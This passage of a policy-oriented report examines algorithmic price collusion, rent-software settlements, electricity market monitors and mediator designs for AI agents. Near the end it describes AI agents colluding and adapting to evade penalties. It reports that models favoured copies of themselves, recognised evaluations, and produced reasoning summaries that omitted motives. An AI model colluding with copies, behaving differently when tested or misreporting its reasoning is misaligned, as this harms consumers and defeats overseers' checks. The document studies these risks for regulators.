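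Under the terms filed in November 2025, RealPage's software may generally use only public data and that landlord's own confidential data when it recommends a rent to a landlord. RealPage may train its models on other landlords' confidential data if the data are at least 12 months old and do not come from active leases. Its existing models may distinguish between states but not between cities, and new models may not use confidential data to distinguish between areas at all.

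RealPage must also let recommended rents fall as far below the floor, in percentage terms, as they can rise above the ceiling. It may not reward landlords for accepting its recommendations. A monitor chosen by the government and paid by RealPage will check compliance for three years, with a possible extension of 18 months. The government may also inspect the software's code.

The American Antitrust Institute, a nonprofit that promotes competition, points out that RealPage can keep collecting its customers' confidential data every night. It also finds the definitions ambiguous, because one reading would still let RealPage use all its customers' current data to advise each of them. The institute thinks the stricter reading fits the text better, and the Justice Department's explanation supports that reading.

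Its more serious objection is that a shared pricing rule can work without secret data. RealPage could recommend a 20% increase to every landlord in a city. Each landlord would expect its competitors to have received similar advice, so it could safely raise rents by 10%. The trade association's mediator likewise needs no data about either seller to play the high price (H). Limits on data block schemes that depend on sellers' private reports about demand, such as the one Dai and Merotto describe, but not simpler ones.

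The institute therefore asks the Justice Department to keep watching rents and reopen the case if they stay above the competitive level. This is a good proposal because it would check the effect on renters as well as the software's inputs. But it requires an estimate of the competitive rent, which is as hard to make here as in the schemes for damages and vetoes.

In its *Final Judgment* (2026) against Greystar, one of the landlords, the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of North Carolina set a stricter rule on training. Greystar may not use software trained on other owners' confidential data, however old. But the judgment exempts any RealPage product that complies with RealPage's own settlement, so the looser rule applies to the software at the centre of the case. Greystar also may not combine confidential data from buildings it manages for different owners, or agree with another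 landlord to use a particular product.

A landlord could try to avoid such rules by building its own software. The proposed settlement with Willow Bridge, another landlord, addresses this by barring the company's in-house software from using third parties' confidential data in training or in recommending rents (Department of Justice, 2026).

Renters had to seek compensation in separate suits, which began in late 2022. In October 2026 a court approved settlements with RealPage and landlords worth nearly \$360 million (Strupp 2026, *Realpage rent-pricing case wraps with nearly $360M to renters*). According to Scripps News' *Overpay on rent?*, millions of renters may be eligible, and those who paid more rent may receive more. If three million people claimed, they would get an average of \$120 each before fees and taxes. The money compensates renters for past conduct but gives them no say in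 how landlords use the software now.

### The law on shared pricing algorithms

US federal law bans agreements that restrain trade. Sellers can follow each other's prices without making such an agreement, so tacit collusion is generally legal, as Mondaq's *Algorithmic Price-Fixing* explains. When competitors use the same software, the legal question is often whether they have agreed to anything with one another.

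Two federal appeals courts considered this question in cases about the same hotel-pricing software. In August 2025 the Ninth Circuit upheld the dismissal of a suit against Las Vegas hotels. According to Mondaq's *Room Rate Roulette*, the plaintiffs had not sufficiently alleged that the software used one hotel's confidential data to advise another. In July 2026 the Third Circuit revived a suit against Atlantic City hotels in which the plaintiffs did allege this. They also alleged that the hotels accepted about 90% of the software's recommendations and that the software scored each hotel on how often it overrode them.

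The Third Circuit allowed the case to proceed but did not decide whether the hotels had colluded. Goerlich, Powell and colleagues (2026), in *Third Circuit Reinstates Algorithmic Price Fixing Claims Against Casino Hotels*, see a possible conflict between the courts, which the Supreme Court left unresolved when it declined to review the Las Vegas case. Mondaq's *Leaving Las Vegas* attributes the different results to differences in the facts alleged. On either view, pooling confidential data greatly increases the legal risk, while the risk of a shared rule that uses only public data is less clear.

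Several states have gone further than federal law. National Law Review's *Algorithmic Pricing Under Fire* describes the laws in California and Connecticut, and Mondaq's *New York Algorithmic Pricing Law Enacted As Other Jurisdictions Weigh Controls* covers New York's.

| State | Markets | What the law forbids |
|---|---|---|
| California | All | Using a shared tool that draws on competitors' data as part of a conspiracy, or coercing someone to adopt its recommendations |
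| Connecticut | Rental housing | Setting rents or occupancy with software that processes competitors' nonpublic data |
| New York | Rental housing | Using software that recommends rents from data other than the user's own |

RealPage has challenged New York's law on free-speech grounds. As of January 2026, the state had agreed not to enforce it against RealPage and its customers until a court ruled on the company's request for an injunction. A Senate bill was also still in committee at that time. It would presume an agreement when companies share sensitive information through a pricing algorithm.

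California's law could also discourage useful cooperation. Mondaq's *Algorithmic Pricing Risk* explains that the law covers tools that influence "commercial terms" as well as prices, including service levels and availability, and that competitors' data count even if they are public. A mediator for joint delivery (J) would probably meet this definition. It would be legal unless it were part of a conspiracy to restrain trade or somebody coerced a seller into following it, but cautious sellers might still avoid it.

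In the European Union and the United Kingdom, general competition law applies to shared algorithms. It bans agreements between competitors and "concerted practices", a looser kind of coordination. The European Commission's 2023 guidelines on cooperation between competitors warn that competitors can exchange sensitive information through a shared pricing tool. In the Eturas case, the operator of a Lithuanian booking system told travel agencies that the system would cap their online discounts at 3%. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2016 that a court could presume that agencies that knew of the message had taken part in a concerted practice, unless they had, for example, objected to it or reported it. If an AI agent receives such a message, its owner may never see it, so courts may have to decide whether the owner counts as knowing of it.

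### An operator that coordinates power plants

Electricity supply has to match demand at every moment, so competing power plants need a coordinator. PJM, the largest US system operator, runs the grid and the wholesale market in all or part of 13 states and Washington, DC. Plant owners submit offers listing the prices at which they will produce. PJM chooses the cheapest combination that the power lines can carry and tells each plant how much to produce.

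PJM therefore acts as a mediator for the plants, but it aims to meet demand at the lowest cost, not to maximise their profit. Its members, which include power producers, utilities and large customers, elect its board. Nobody on the board is allowed to have financial ties to companies in the market. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) must approve PJM's rules, and companies and customers can challenge them before FERC and then in court.

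Federal regulators encouraged utilities to join operators such as PJM but did not require it. But a plant that sells through PJM's market has to follow PJM's instructions, and plants that are paid to be available generally have to offer their power every day. A voluntary mediator needs exclusivity or a subsidy to keep sellers from moving to a rival. PJM has exclusivity because the grid can have only one operator.

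Plants can abuse this system by charging too much when the grid cannot do without them. When a power line is congested, PJM checks whether it could still meet demand if a seller and its two largest competitors withheld their power. If it could not, PJM can replace the seller's offer with one based on the seller's costs.

A separate company, Monitoring Analytics, watches the market and can see plants' offers and cost data. It cannot fine anyone, but it refers suspected violations to FERC, which can. Idowu and colleagues report that electricity regulators routinely screen bids and prices for signs of collusion, such as unusually similar prices or plants holding back capacity together. They cite research in which machine learning improved these screens.

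A case in California shows that this kind of monitoring can work. The state's market monitor reported suspicious bids from a JPMorgan subsidiary that had found ways to collect compensation payments meant for plants that could not cover their costs. In 2013 the subsidiary agreed to pay \$410 million, including \$125 million in returned profits, without admitting a violation. The monitor could see every bid, and FERC had the power to impose penalties. But the case involved one company exploiting the operator's rules, so it is not evidence that monitors can catch a cartel.

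Monitoring achieved much less in Texas. During a winter storm in February 2021, the state's utility commission ordered ERCOT, the Texas system operator, to set the wholesale price at its legal maximum of \$9,000 per megawatt-hour while power was short enough to require blackouts. ERCOT kept the price there for more than 30 hours after it had stopped ordering blackouts. Potomac Economics, the independent market monitor, identified the problem within weeks, estimated the extra cost at \$16 billion and recommended a correction. The commission refused, and the monitor had no authority to change the prices itself. In 2024 the Texas Supreme Court upheld the commission's orders.

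### Choices for a mediator of AI agents

A mediator for the two sellers could copy much of PJM's structure. The last column proposes one way to do so:

| Choice | RealPage before the settlement | PJM | Mediator for joint delivery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ownership and control | Private company serving landlords | Board without financial ties to traders | Public body independent of both sellers |
| Mandate | Landlords' revenue | Reliable supply at the lowest cost | Total welfare, with consumers no worse off than at LL |
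| Access to data | Competitors' leases and occupancy | Plants' offers and costs | Parcels, routes and delivery costs |
| Policy | Proprietary software | Public rules approved by FERC | Public rules and code |
| Audit | No court-appointed monitor | Separate market monitor | Separate auditor that also sees prices |
| Appeal | Landlords could override recommendations | FERC, then the courts | Open to sellers and consumers |
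| Liability | Antitrust suits | Fines for breaking market rules | Sellers answer for false data, the operator for breaking its policy |
| Outsiders | No role | State consumer advocates can vote as members | Consumer body with a veto |

The mediator can plan deliveries without knowing the sellers' prices, so it should not collect them and risk a leak that would help a cartel. An auditor needs prices to check whether consumers are as well off as the mediator's calculations suggest. The Texas case is a good reason to give the auditor more than the right to publish a report, such as the power to suspend a plan until an appeal body has reviewed it.

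Liability is harder to assign when the participants are AI agents. Idowu and colleagues warn that investigators may be unable to trace a collusive outcome to a particular agent, let alone to part of its training. A log of what each agent submitted and what the mediator did with it would make it easier to hold the agents' owners responsible for false reports and the operator responsible for departing from the policy. If everyone followed the policy and it turned out to harm consumers, neither would be at fault. The operator should have to compensate consumers even then, because otherwise it would have little reason to correct a bad policy quickly.

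The consumers' veto could block a plan before it took effect, whereas renters waited about four years from the first suits against RealPage to the approval of their settlement. PJM's members include state consumer advocates, but a vote protects consumers much less than a veto if companies can outvote them.

### Capture and misuse of power

Putting a public body in control of a mediator does not ensure that the mediator will serve the public. Regulators who work closely with an industry for years can come to see its problems the way its managers do, which Idowu and colleagues call "cognitive capture". Some agencies rotate their staff to reduce this risk, but in a technical field the new staff know less about the companies they oversee.

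Companies can also influence an intermediary through its board. When California's electricity market opened in 1998, representatives of utilities, power producers and customers sat on the system operator's board. In December 2000, during the state's power crisis, FERC ordered the operator to replace them with independent members. California instead let its governor appoint a new board, which moved control from the market's participants to a politician. A federal court later ruled that FERC could not force the operator to replace its board.

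An operator may also try to control its own monitor. PJM's monitoring unit was originally part of PJM. In 2007 the unit's head told FERC that PJM's managers had interfered with the unit's work, and in 2008 the unit became a separate company under a settlement. RealPage pays for its own monitor, which raises a similar concern, but the government chooses the monitor and approves the terms.

After the storm in Texas, the chairman of the utility commission told investors on a private call that he would try to keep the high prices from being reversed. Customers who had paid those prices were not on the call. The chairman resigned after a magazine reported it. The call raised the question of whom the regulator was listening to, though the chairman's remark does not prove that investors influenced the decision.

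Even a regulator that no company influences can misuse a mediator. Suppose the government takes half of the two sellers' profits in tax. It collects 4 if both charge the high price and 3 if they share deliveries, so a government short of money would gain from having its mediator announce H. The exclusivity that protects the mediator from the trade association would then also protect the government's cartel from competition. Sellers should therefore keep the right to act for themselves, even if they may not use another mediator. But that right will not help consumers if the sellers are happy with the plan, so consumers still need the veto and the appeal.

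### Technical substitutes for trust

*Cooperative AI via Decentralized Commitment Devices* (Sun, Stephenson and colleagues, 2023) draws on experience with blockchains, which are records that many computers maintain together. The operators who put transactions in order can see others' pending trades and insert their own first. A mediator that sees AI agents' plans could exploit those plans in the same way, or take a bribe to misreport them. Cryptography can limit what an operator sees and make it easier to detect when an operator breaks its rules.

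*Secure multi-party computation* lets participants calculate a joint result without revealing their own figures. Suppose three sellers with 40, 70 and 90 parcels want to know their total. Each seller splits its number into three random parts, keeps one and sends one to each of the others. The seller with 40 parcels might use 15, 60 and −35. Each seller then adds up the three parts it holds and announces the sum. The announced sums add up to 200, but no seller has learned another's number. More complex versions could work out an entire delivery plan.

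The method works just as well for a cartel. The graphite cartel's shared calculator produced the same kind of total, and with cryptography its members would not have had to trust one another not to look.

*Attested hardware* runs a program in a sealed part of a chip, where even the computer's owner should be unable to read or alter it. The chip signs a fingerprint of the code, which participants can compare with the fingerprint of the code they approved. They still have to trust the chip's manufacturer, and researchers have repeatedly found flaws in such chips.

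A *binding commitment* is a promise that software enforces, for example by holding a seller's deposit and paying it to the other side if the seller breaks the agreement. There are two main ways to check that a participant has kept a commitment. A cryptographic proof can show that a program produced a result without revealing the program's inputs. Sun and colleagues reported in 2023 that such proofs made a model the size of GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, 10 to 20 times slower. Most systems in use instead watch for violations and punish them afterwards, which works badly when one violation can earn more than the penalty.

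All these methods can show that a mediator followed its policy, but not that the policy is fair. A chip would certify the cartel's plan just as it would the plan for joint delivery. Attestation could help the trade association, because sellers would no longer have to trust its staff. Secure computation could also leave investigators with no central database of competitors' secrets to examine. The Greystar judgment would still apply to such a system, because it forbids software that uses other owners' confidential data, whether or not anybody can read the data.

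A fair policy can also produce a harmful result if somebody supplies false data. Suppose the mediator maximises total welfare, so it should choose joint delivery (17) over the cartel (12). If the sellers persuade the operator that consumers would get 10 under the cartel instead of 4, the cartel's calculated total rises to 18. The mediator will then choose the cartel, and the cryptographic proof will correctly show that it followed its published policy.

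## What changes as the number and ability of agents grow

Most of the evidence so far comes from markets with two or three sellers, many of them run by simple algorithms. With more sellers, a mediator has more cases to plan for, and the sellers' actions usually affect more outsiders. Owners can copy software agents, which makes it harder to tell how many parties there are. More capable agents may also find ways around rules that worked on weaker ones.

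### A plan for every group

A mediator's plan has to cover every group of agents that might delegate to it. With n agents, there are 2ⁿ − 1 such groups, because each agent either delegates or doesn't, and the empty group needs no plan. Two sellers can form 3 groups, ten can form 1,023 and twenty can form 1,048,575.

Ivanov and colleagues train one neural network for all groups instead of storing a separate policy for each. The network takes the list of delegating agents as an input, so what it learns about one group carries over to similar ones. It also chooses each agent's action separately, because the number of joint actions, like the number of groups, grows exponentially with the number of agents. This design let them train a mediator for 25 agents, which can form more than 33 million groups. But a mediator that draws each action separately can't carry out a plan such as sending exactly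 one randomly chosen job to the second machine.

If the plan depends only on how many agents delegate, as in *CoopEval*, it needs just 20 entries for twenty agents. This works well if the agents are interchangeable, but it can't treat a large seller differently from a small one. A compromise is to sort agents into types and count how many of each type delegate. With ten large and ten small sellers, this takes 11 × 11 − 1 = 120 entries. Short plans are also easier for agents to write, and the language models in *CoopEval* already proposed weaker mediators in some games than in others.

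The simplest plan has only two entries: cooperate if everyone delegates, and otherwise compete. It can support a large cartel as well as joint delivery, so the exponential growth in the number of possible groups does not protect consumers. But one refusal ends cooperation. In the public goods experiment with 25 agents, each delegated 93% of the time. If refusals were independent, all 25 would delegate in only about 18% of rounds. The trained mediator did much better because it also had plans for partial groups.

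Stopping agents from leaving as a group is harder than stopping them from leaving individually. With ten agents, a mediator has to deter 10 possible departures by individuals but 1,023 by groups of any size, and each group may have many alternatives. For that reason, Ivanov and colleagues leave this problem to future work. A regulator can't ignore it, because sellers would move to a rival mediator as a group.

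### Finding the best rule

A regulator or platform that commits to a rule also has to predict how sellers will respond. *Computing a Pessimistic Leader-Follower Equilibrium with Multiple Followers* (Coniglio, Gatti and Marchesi, 2018) studies a leader that commits to a strategy and followers that then settle on a Nash equilibrium without randomising. The same commitment may allow several equilibria. If the followers choose the one the leader likes best, a computer can find the leader's best commitment by checking each combination of the followers' actions in turn.

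If the followers choose the equilibrium that is worst for the leader, the problem is NP-hard with only two followers, so no known method solves every case in time that grows polynomially with the size of the game. With three or more followers, no polynomial-time method can guarantee even a rough approximation unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt. A cautious regulator needs to solve this pessimistic version because sellers that can use either its mediator or the trade association's would prefer the equilibrium that is worse for consumers.

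Even the optimistic version is easy to solve only relative to the size of the payoff table, which for ten sellers with 15 possible prices each must cover about 577 billion price combinations. *Computing the Strategy to Commit to in Polymatrix Games (Extended Version)* (2018) identifies two classes of games in which both versions can be solved in polynomial time, but only if the number of followers is fixed.

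These results concern the hardest cases and do not rule out a good rule for a particular market. The hand-built display rule for two sellers uses only the lowest price and two fixed bounds, so a platform could apply it to any number of sellers. Its benefits with more than two are untested. A rule that specifies a separate response to every list of prices becomes much larger with more sellers. With 15 possible prices, there are 120 different lists for two interchangeable sellers and nearly 2 million for ten.

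Computational hardness also limits mediators that only give advice. In games with many players and a compact description, an adviser can often find some correlated equilibrium quickly, but *Finding Any Nontrivial Coarse Correlated Equilibrium Is Hard* (Barman and Ligett, 2015) shows that finding one with a higher total payoff than the worst is NP-hard. The paper also identifies an exception for games in which each player's payoff depends only on its own action and a few totals across players, as in standard models of price and quantity competition. Twenty interchangeable sellers with three actions each have about 3.5 billion combinations of actions, but only 231 possible counts of how many chose each action.

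*Privacy and Truthful Equilibrium Selection for Aggregative Games* (Cummings, Kearns and colleagues, 2014) uses this structure to build an adviser that selects a nearly optimal equilibrium. Its computing time grows polynomially with the number of players but exponentially with the number of totals. The adviser limits how much one player's report can change the advice to others, so players gain little by lying. If we ignore logarithmic terms, its error halves when the number of players grows eightfold.

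The method covers only goals that add up a separate score for each player's action. Consumer surplus usually doesn't have this form, because what buyers gain from one shop's low price depends on what other shops charge. The adviser also cannot enforce its advice, so it could not get the two sellers to share deliveries. *Robust Mediators in Large Games* (Kearns, Pai and colleagues, 2015) covers all games in which each player has little effect on the others, but its general method requires a mediator that can verify reports, and the mediator's designer does not control which equilibrium results.

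Larger groups of agents can also do without a mediator, such as shared advice software, more easily. *Communication games, sequential equilibrium, and mediators* (2023) recounts a theorem by Abraham and colleagues about equilibria that no group of up to k players can profitably leave. If there are more than 3k players, they can replace the mediator by talking among themselves. Four sellers are therefore enough if the only concern is that one might cheat. A ban on shared advice software could be easier to evade in a market with four sellers than in one with two.

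Another shortcut is to train a model of how followers respond. In the display-rule experiment by Gerstgrasser and colleagues, one training run of the platform required 20,000 computations of how two sellers would adapt. To reduce such computation, Gerstgrasser and colleagues train a follower on many possible rules and then reuse it without further training. They tested this with two agents playing *Space Invaders* and trading ammunition. The follower received the leader's five prices, or offers to buy, and adjusted its play and trading.

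This method currently handles only one follower, and Gerstgrasser and colleagues leave open how to model several followers that also respond to one another. They warn that a leader may exploit errors in the simulated followers and then fail with real ones.

### Measuring what happens to outsiders

A regulator can measure a large population by sampling it. Suppose it allows joint delivery in randomly chosen areas and compares shoppers there with shoppers elsewhere. Suppose also that the surplus figures in the example are averages per shopper, with a standard deviation of 10 between shoppers. If the regulator wants the effect to be four times its standard error, it needs about 3,200 shoppers in each group to detect a gain of 1, as under joint delivery, but only 89 to detect a loss of 6, as under the cartel. These sample sizes don't depend on the total number of shoppers.

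It is therefore much easier to catch a harmful plan than to confirm a modest benefit. But the comparison fails if sellers run a cartel in both sets of areas. Idowu and colleagues add that in new uses of AI, nobody may know what competitive behaviour looks like. A sample of shoppers also misses anyone who isn't a customer, such as people who can't afford the high price, courier firms that lose work and rivals that never enter the market.

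Prices are easier to track and cover every sale. In the example, prices distinguish the cartel from competition, but they can't show that joint delivery helps, because sellers charge the same low price with or without it. Gerstgrasser and colleagues calculate consumer surplus from prices using an assumed demand formula. A real regulator would have to estimate how each product's price affects sales of every product, which means 4 effects for two products and 400 for twenty. The formula in the simulations needs far fewer numbers, but it assumes that customers who leave one seller divide among the remaining options in proportion to those options' existing shares, which is wrong if two shops are especially close substitutes.

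Representatives can speak for people missing from sales data. But companies may capture these representatives, who also have more reason to exaggerate than a randomly sampled shopper, whose single answer barely changes the result. Giving every affected group a representative with a veto could block most plans. If each of ten groups independently had a 90% chance of approving a plan, all ten would approve it only about 35% of the time.

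Representatives are best used to challenge the list of people whose welfare counts, not to supply the welfare figures. Regulators can track prices continuously and use samples to find harms that don't show up in prices.

### Copies and new identities

Sanctions and reputation depend on the agent that misbehaved still being there to suffer the consequences. A developer can avoid those consequences by replacing the agent, and Idowu and colleagues point out that no accepted standard exists for deciding when a modified agent counts as a new one.

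The cost of a new identity determines how well reputation works. Suppose sellers meet changing partners, trust newcomers and have a discount factor of 0.9. A seller that cheats can return in the next round under a new name, for a fee. It gains 0.5 by cheating on joint delivery and 1 by cheating on the cartel. Because the fee is paid a round later, it must be at least 0.5/0.9, or 0.56, to deter cheating on joint delivery and 1/0.9, or 1.11, to deter cheating on the cartel. A registration fee between these amounts would support joint delivery but not the cartel. However, the sellers could restore the cartel if every newcomer's partner charged the low price for one round. A returning cheat would then lose 2, more than it had gained.

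Fines and records should therefore attach to the owner rather than the agent. An owner could still hide behind several companies, but setting those up costs more than copying a program. A deposit that the owner forfeits after a violation would also remain in place if the owner replaced the agent.

An owner who runs many copies of an agent can distort any rule that counts agents. If twenty agents vote on a mediator, an owner that runs eleven of them decides the result. On a platform that shows buyers two sellers, one owner could take both places. Copies can also pool what they each see, which weakens limits on information. The adviser designed by Cummings and colleagues relies on each player being small, an assumption that fails when one owner has thousands of agents.

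Agents may also treat their copies differently from strangers. Perrault and Wilder (2026), in *Identity, Incentives, and Cooperative Behavior for AI*, had three models choose tasks that earned credits for themselves and another model, and varied how the prompt described the other model. A model paid 10 credits per round for its upkeep and shut down if its balance fell below zero.

GPT-5.6 Sol valued the other model's credits as much as its own when the prompt described that model as its "continuation" or "fork", or as having similar goals. It often accepted its own shutdown to give a continuation 10,000 extra credits, but almost never did so for a fork, although the two descriptions differed only in that word. Claude Fable 5.1 valued nearly every other model's credits as much as its own, and making its choices public had little effect. Perrault and Wilder warn that small changes in framing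 can alter such behaviour.

Agents that care about copies of themselves could sustain a cartel without any mechanism. Suppose each seller's agent gives the other seller's profit a weight v. In a single encounter, keeping to the high price then yields 4 + 4v and undercutting yields 5, so the high price is an equilibrium if v is at least 1/4. The threshold for joint delivery is the same. An agent's concern for others protects consumers only if it includes consumers. GPT-5.6 Sol's weight of 1 for fictional credits does not show that it would fix prices, but it is a reason to test sellers that run on the same model.

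### More capable agents

Hiding rivals' prices works less well against agents that can infer those prices from their own sales, and it had less effect on GPT-5 Mini than on a smaller model. This kind of inference is harder when there are more sellers. A seller that knows the market's total sales can subtract its own to find a single rival's sales exactly, but with nineteen rivals it learns only their combined sales.

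Capable agents may also adapt to a known rule. Idowu and colleagues expect colluding agents to add noise to their actions, rotate their patterns or find new ways to coordinate once they learn what triggers a penalty. They recommend random audits and periodic rule changes, but they support these points mostly with arguments rather than experiments.

Rules that depend on agents' mistakes are the most likely to fail as agents become more capable. Independent timing, for example, would not stop an agent that raised its price first and waited for others to follow. Rules that make the harmful plan unprofitable should be more reliable, because a capable agent can work out that the plan is not worth following. Che and Kim's fixed payment already assumes suppliers that calculate perfectly, though such suppliers would also notice any gaps in the rule.

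Tests before deployment may not reveal these problems. Perrault and Wilder checked 400 responses from each model for any mention of a test or simulation. GLM 5.3 mentioned a test or simulation in 19% of its responses under the basic prompt and 46% when the prompt called the task an evaluation. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in only 4 responses, although some of its prompts also called the task an evaluation. A model that doesn't mention a test may still have recognized it. GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning summaries also left out motives that its choices suggested, so a regulator should keep checking market outcomes after deployment.

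In the table, "shown" means that a proof, experiment or simulation supports the entry, and "argued" means that only reasoning does. "Untested" marks an open question.

| Proposal | Computation | Information | Identity | Ability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objectives that count outsiders | Argued: little extra work once estimates exist | Argued: needs estimates of outsiders' welfare | Argued: an owner can deploy a copy without the objective | Untested: whether more capable agents keep to it |
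| Payments or vetoes | Argued: agreement gets harder with each veto | Argued: needs an estimate of the competitive outcome | Argued: penalties must follow the owner | Shown in theory: damages can deter sellers that calculate perfectly |
| Limits on what rivals see | Argued: little to compute | Shown in theory: must hide the right conduct to spare useful cooperation | Argued: copies can pool what they see | Shown in one experiment: weaker effect on a more capable model |
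| Randomness | Argued: little to compute | Argued: needs no welfare estimate, but also disrupts useful cooperation | Shown: can fail if agents' choices move together | Untested: effect on language-model sellers |
| Regulator's mediator | Shown: training works with 25 agents; group departures remain unsolved | Argued: needs estimates of outsiders' welfare | Argued: copies can swing votes | Untested: whether agents leave for a rival mediator |
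| Platform display rules | Shown: works with two or three simulated sellers | Shown: can work with hidden costs if demand is known | Argued: one owner can fill several places | Untested: whether learned rules work on other kinds of seller |
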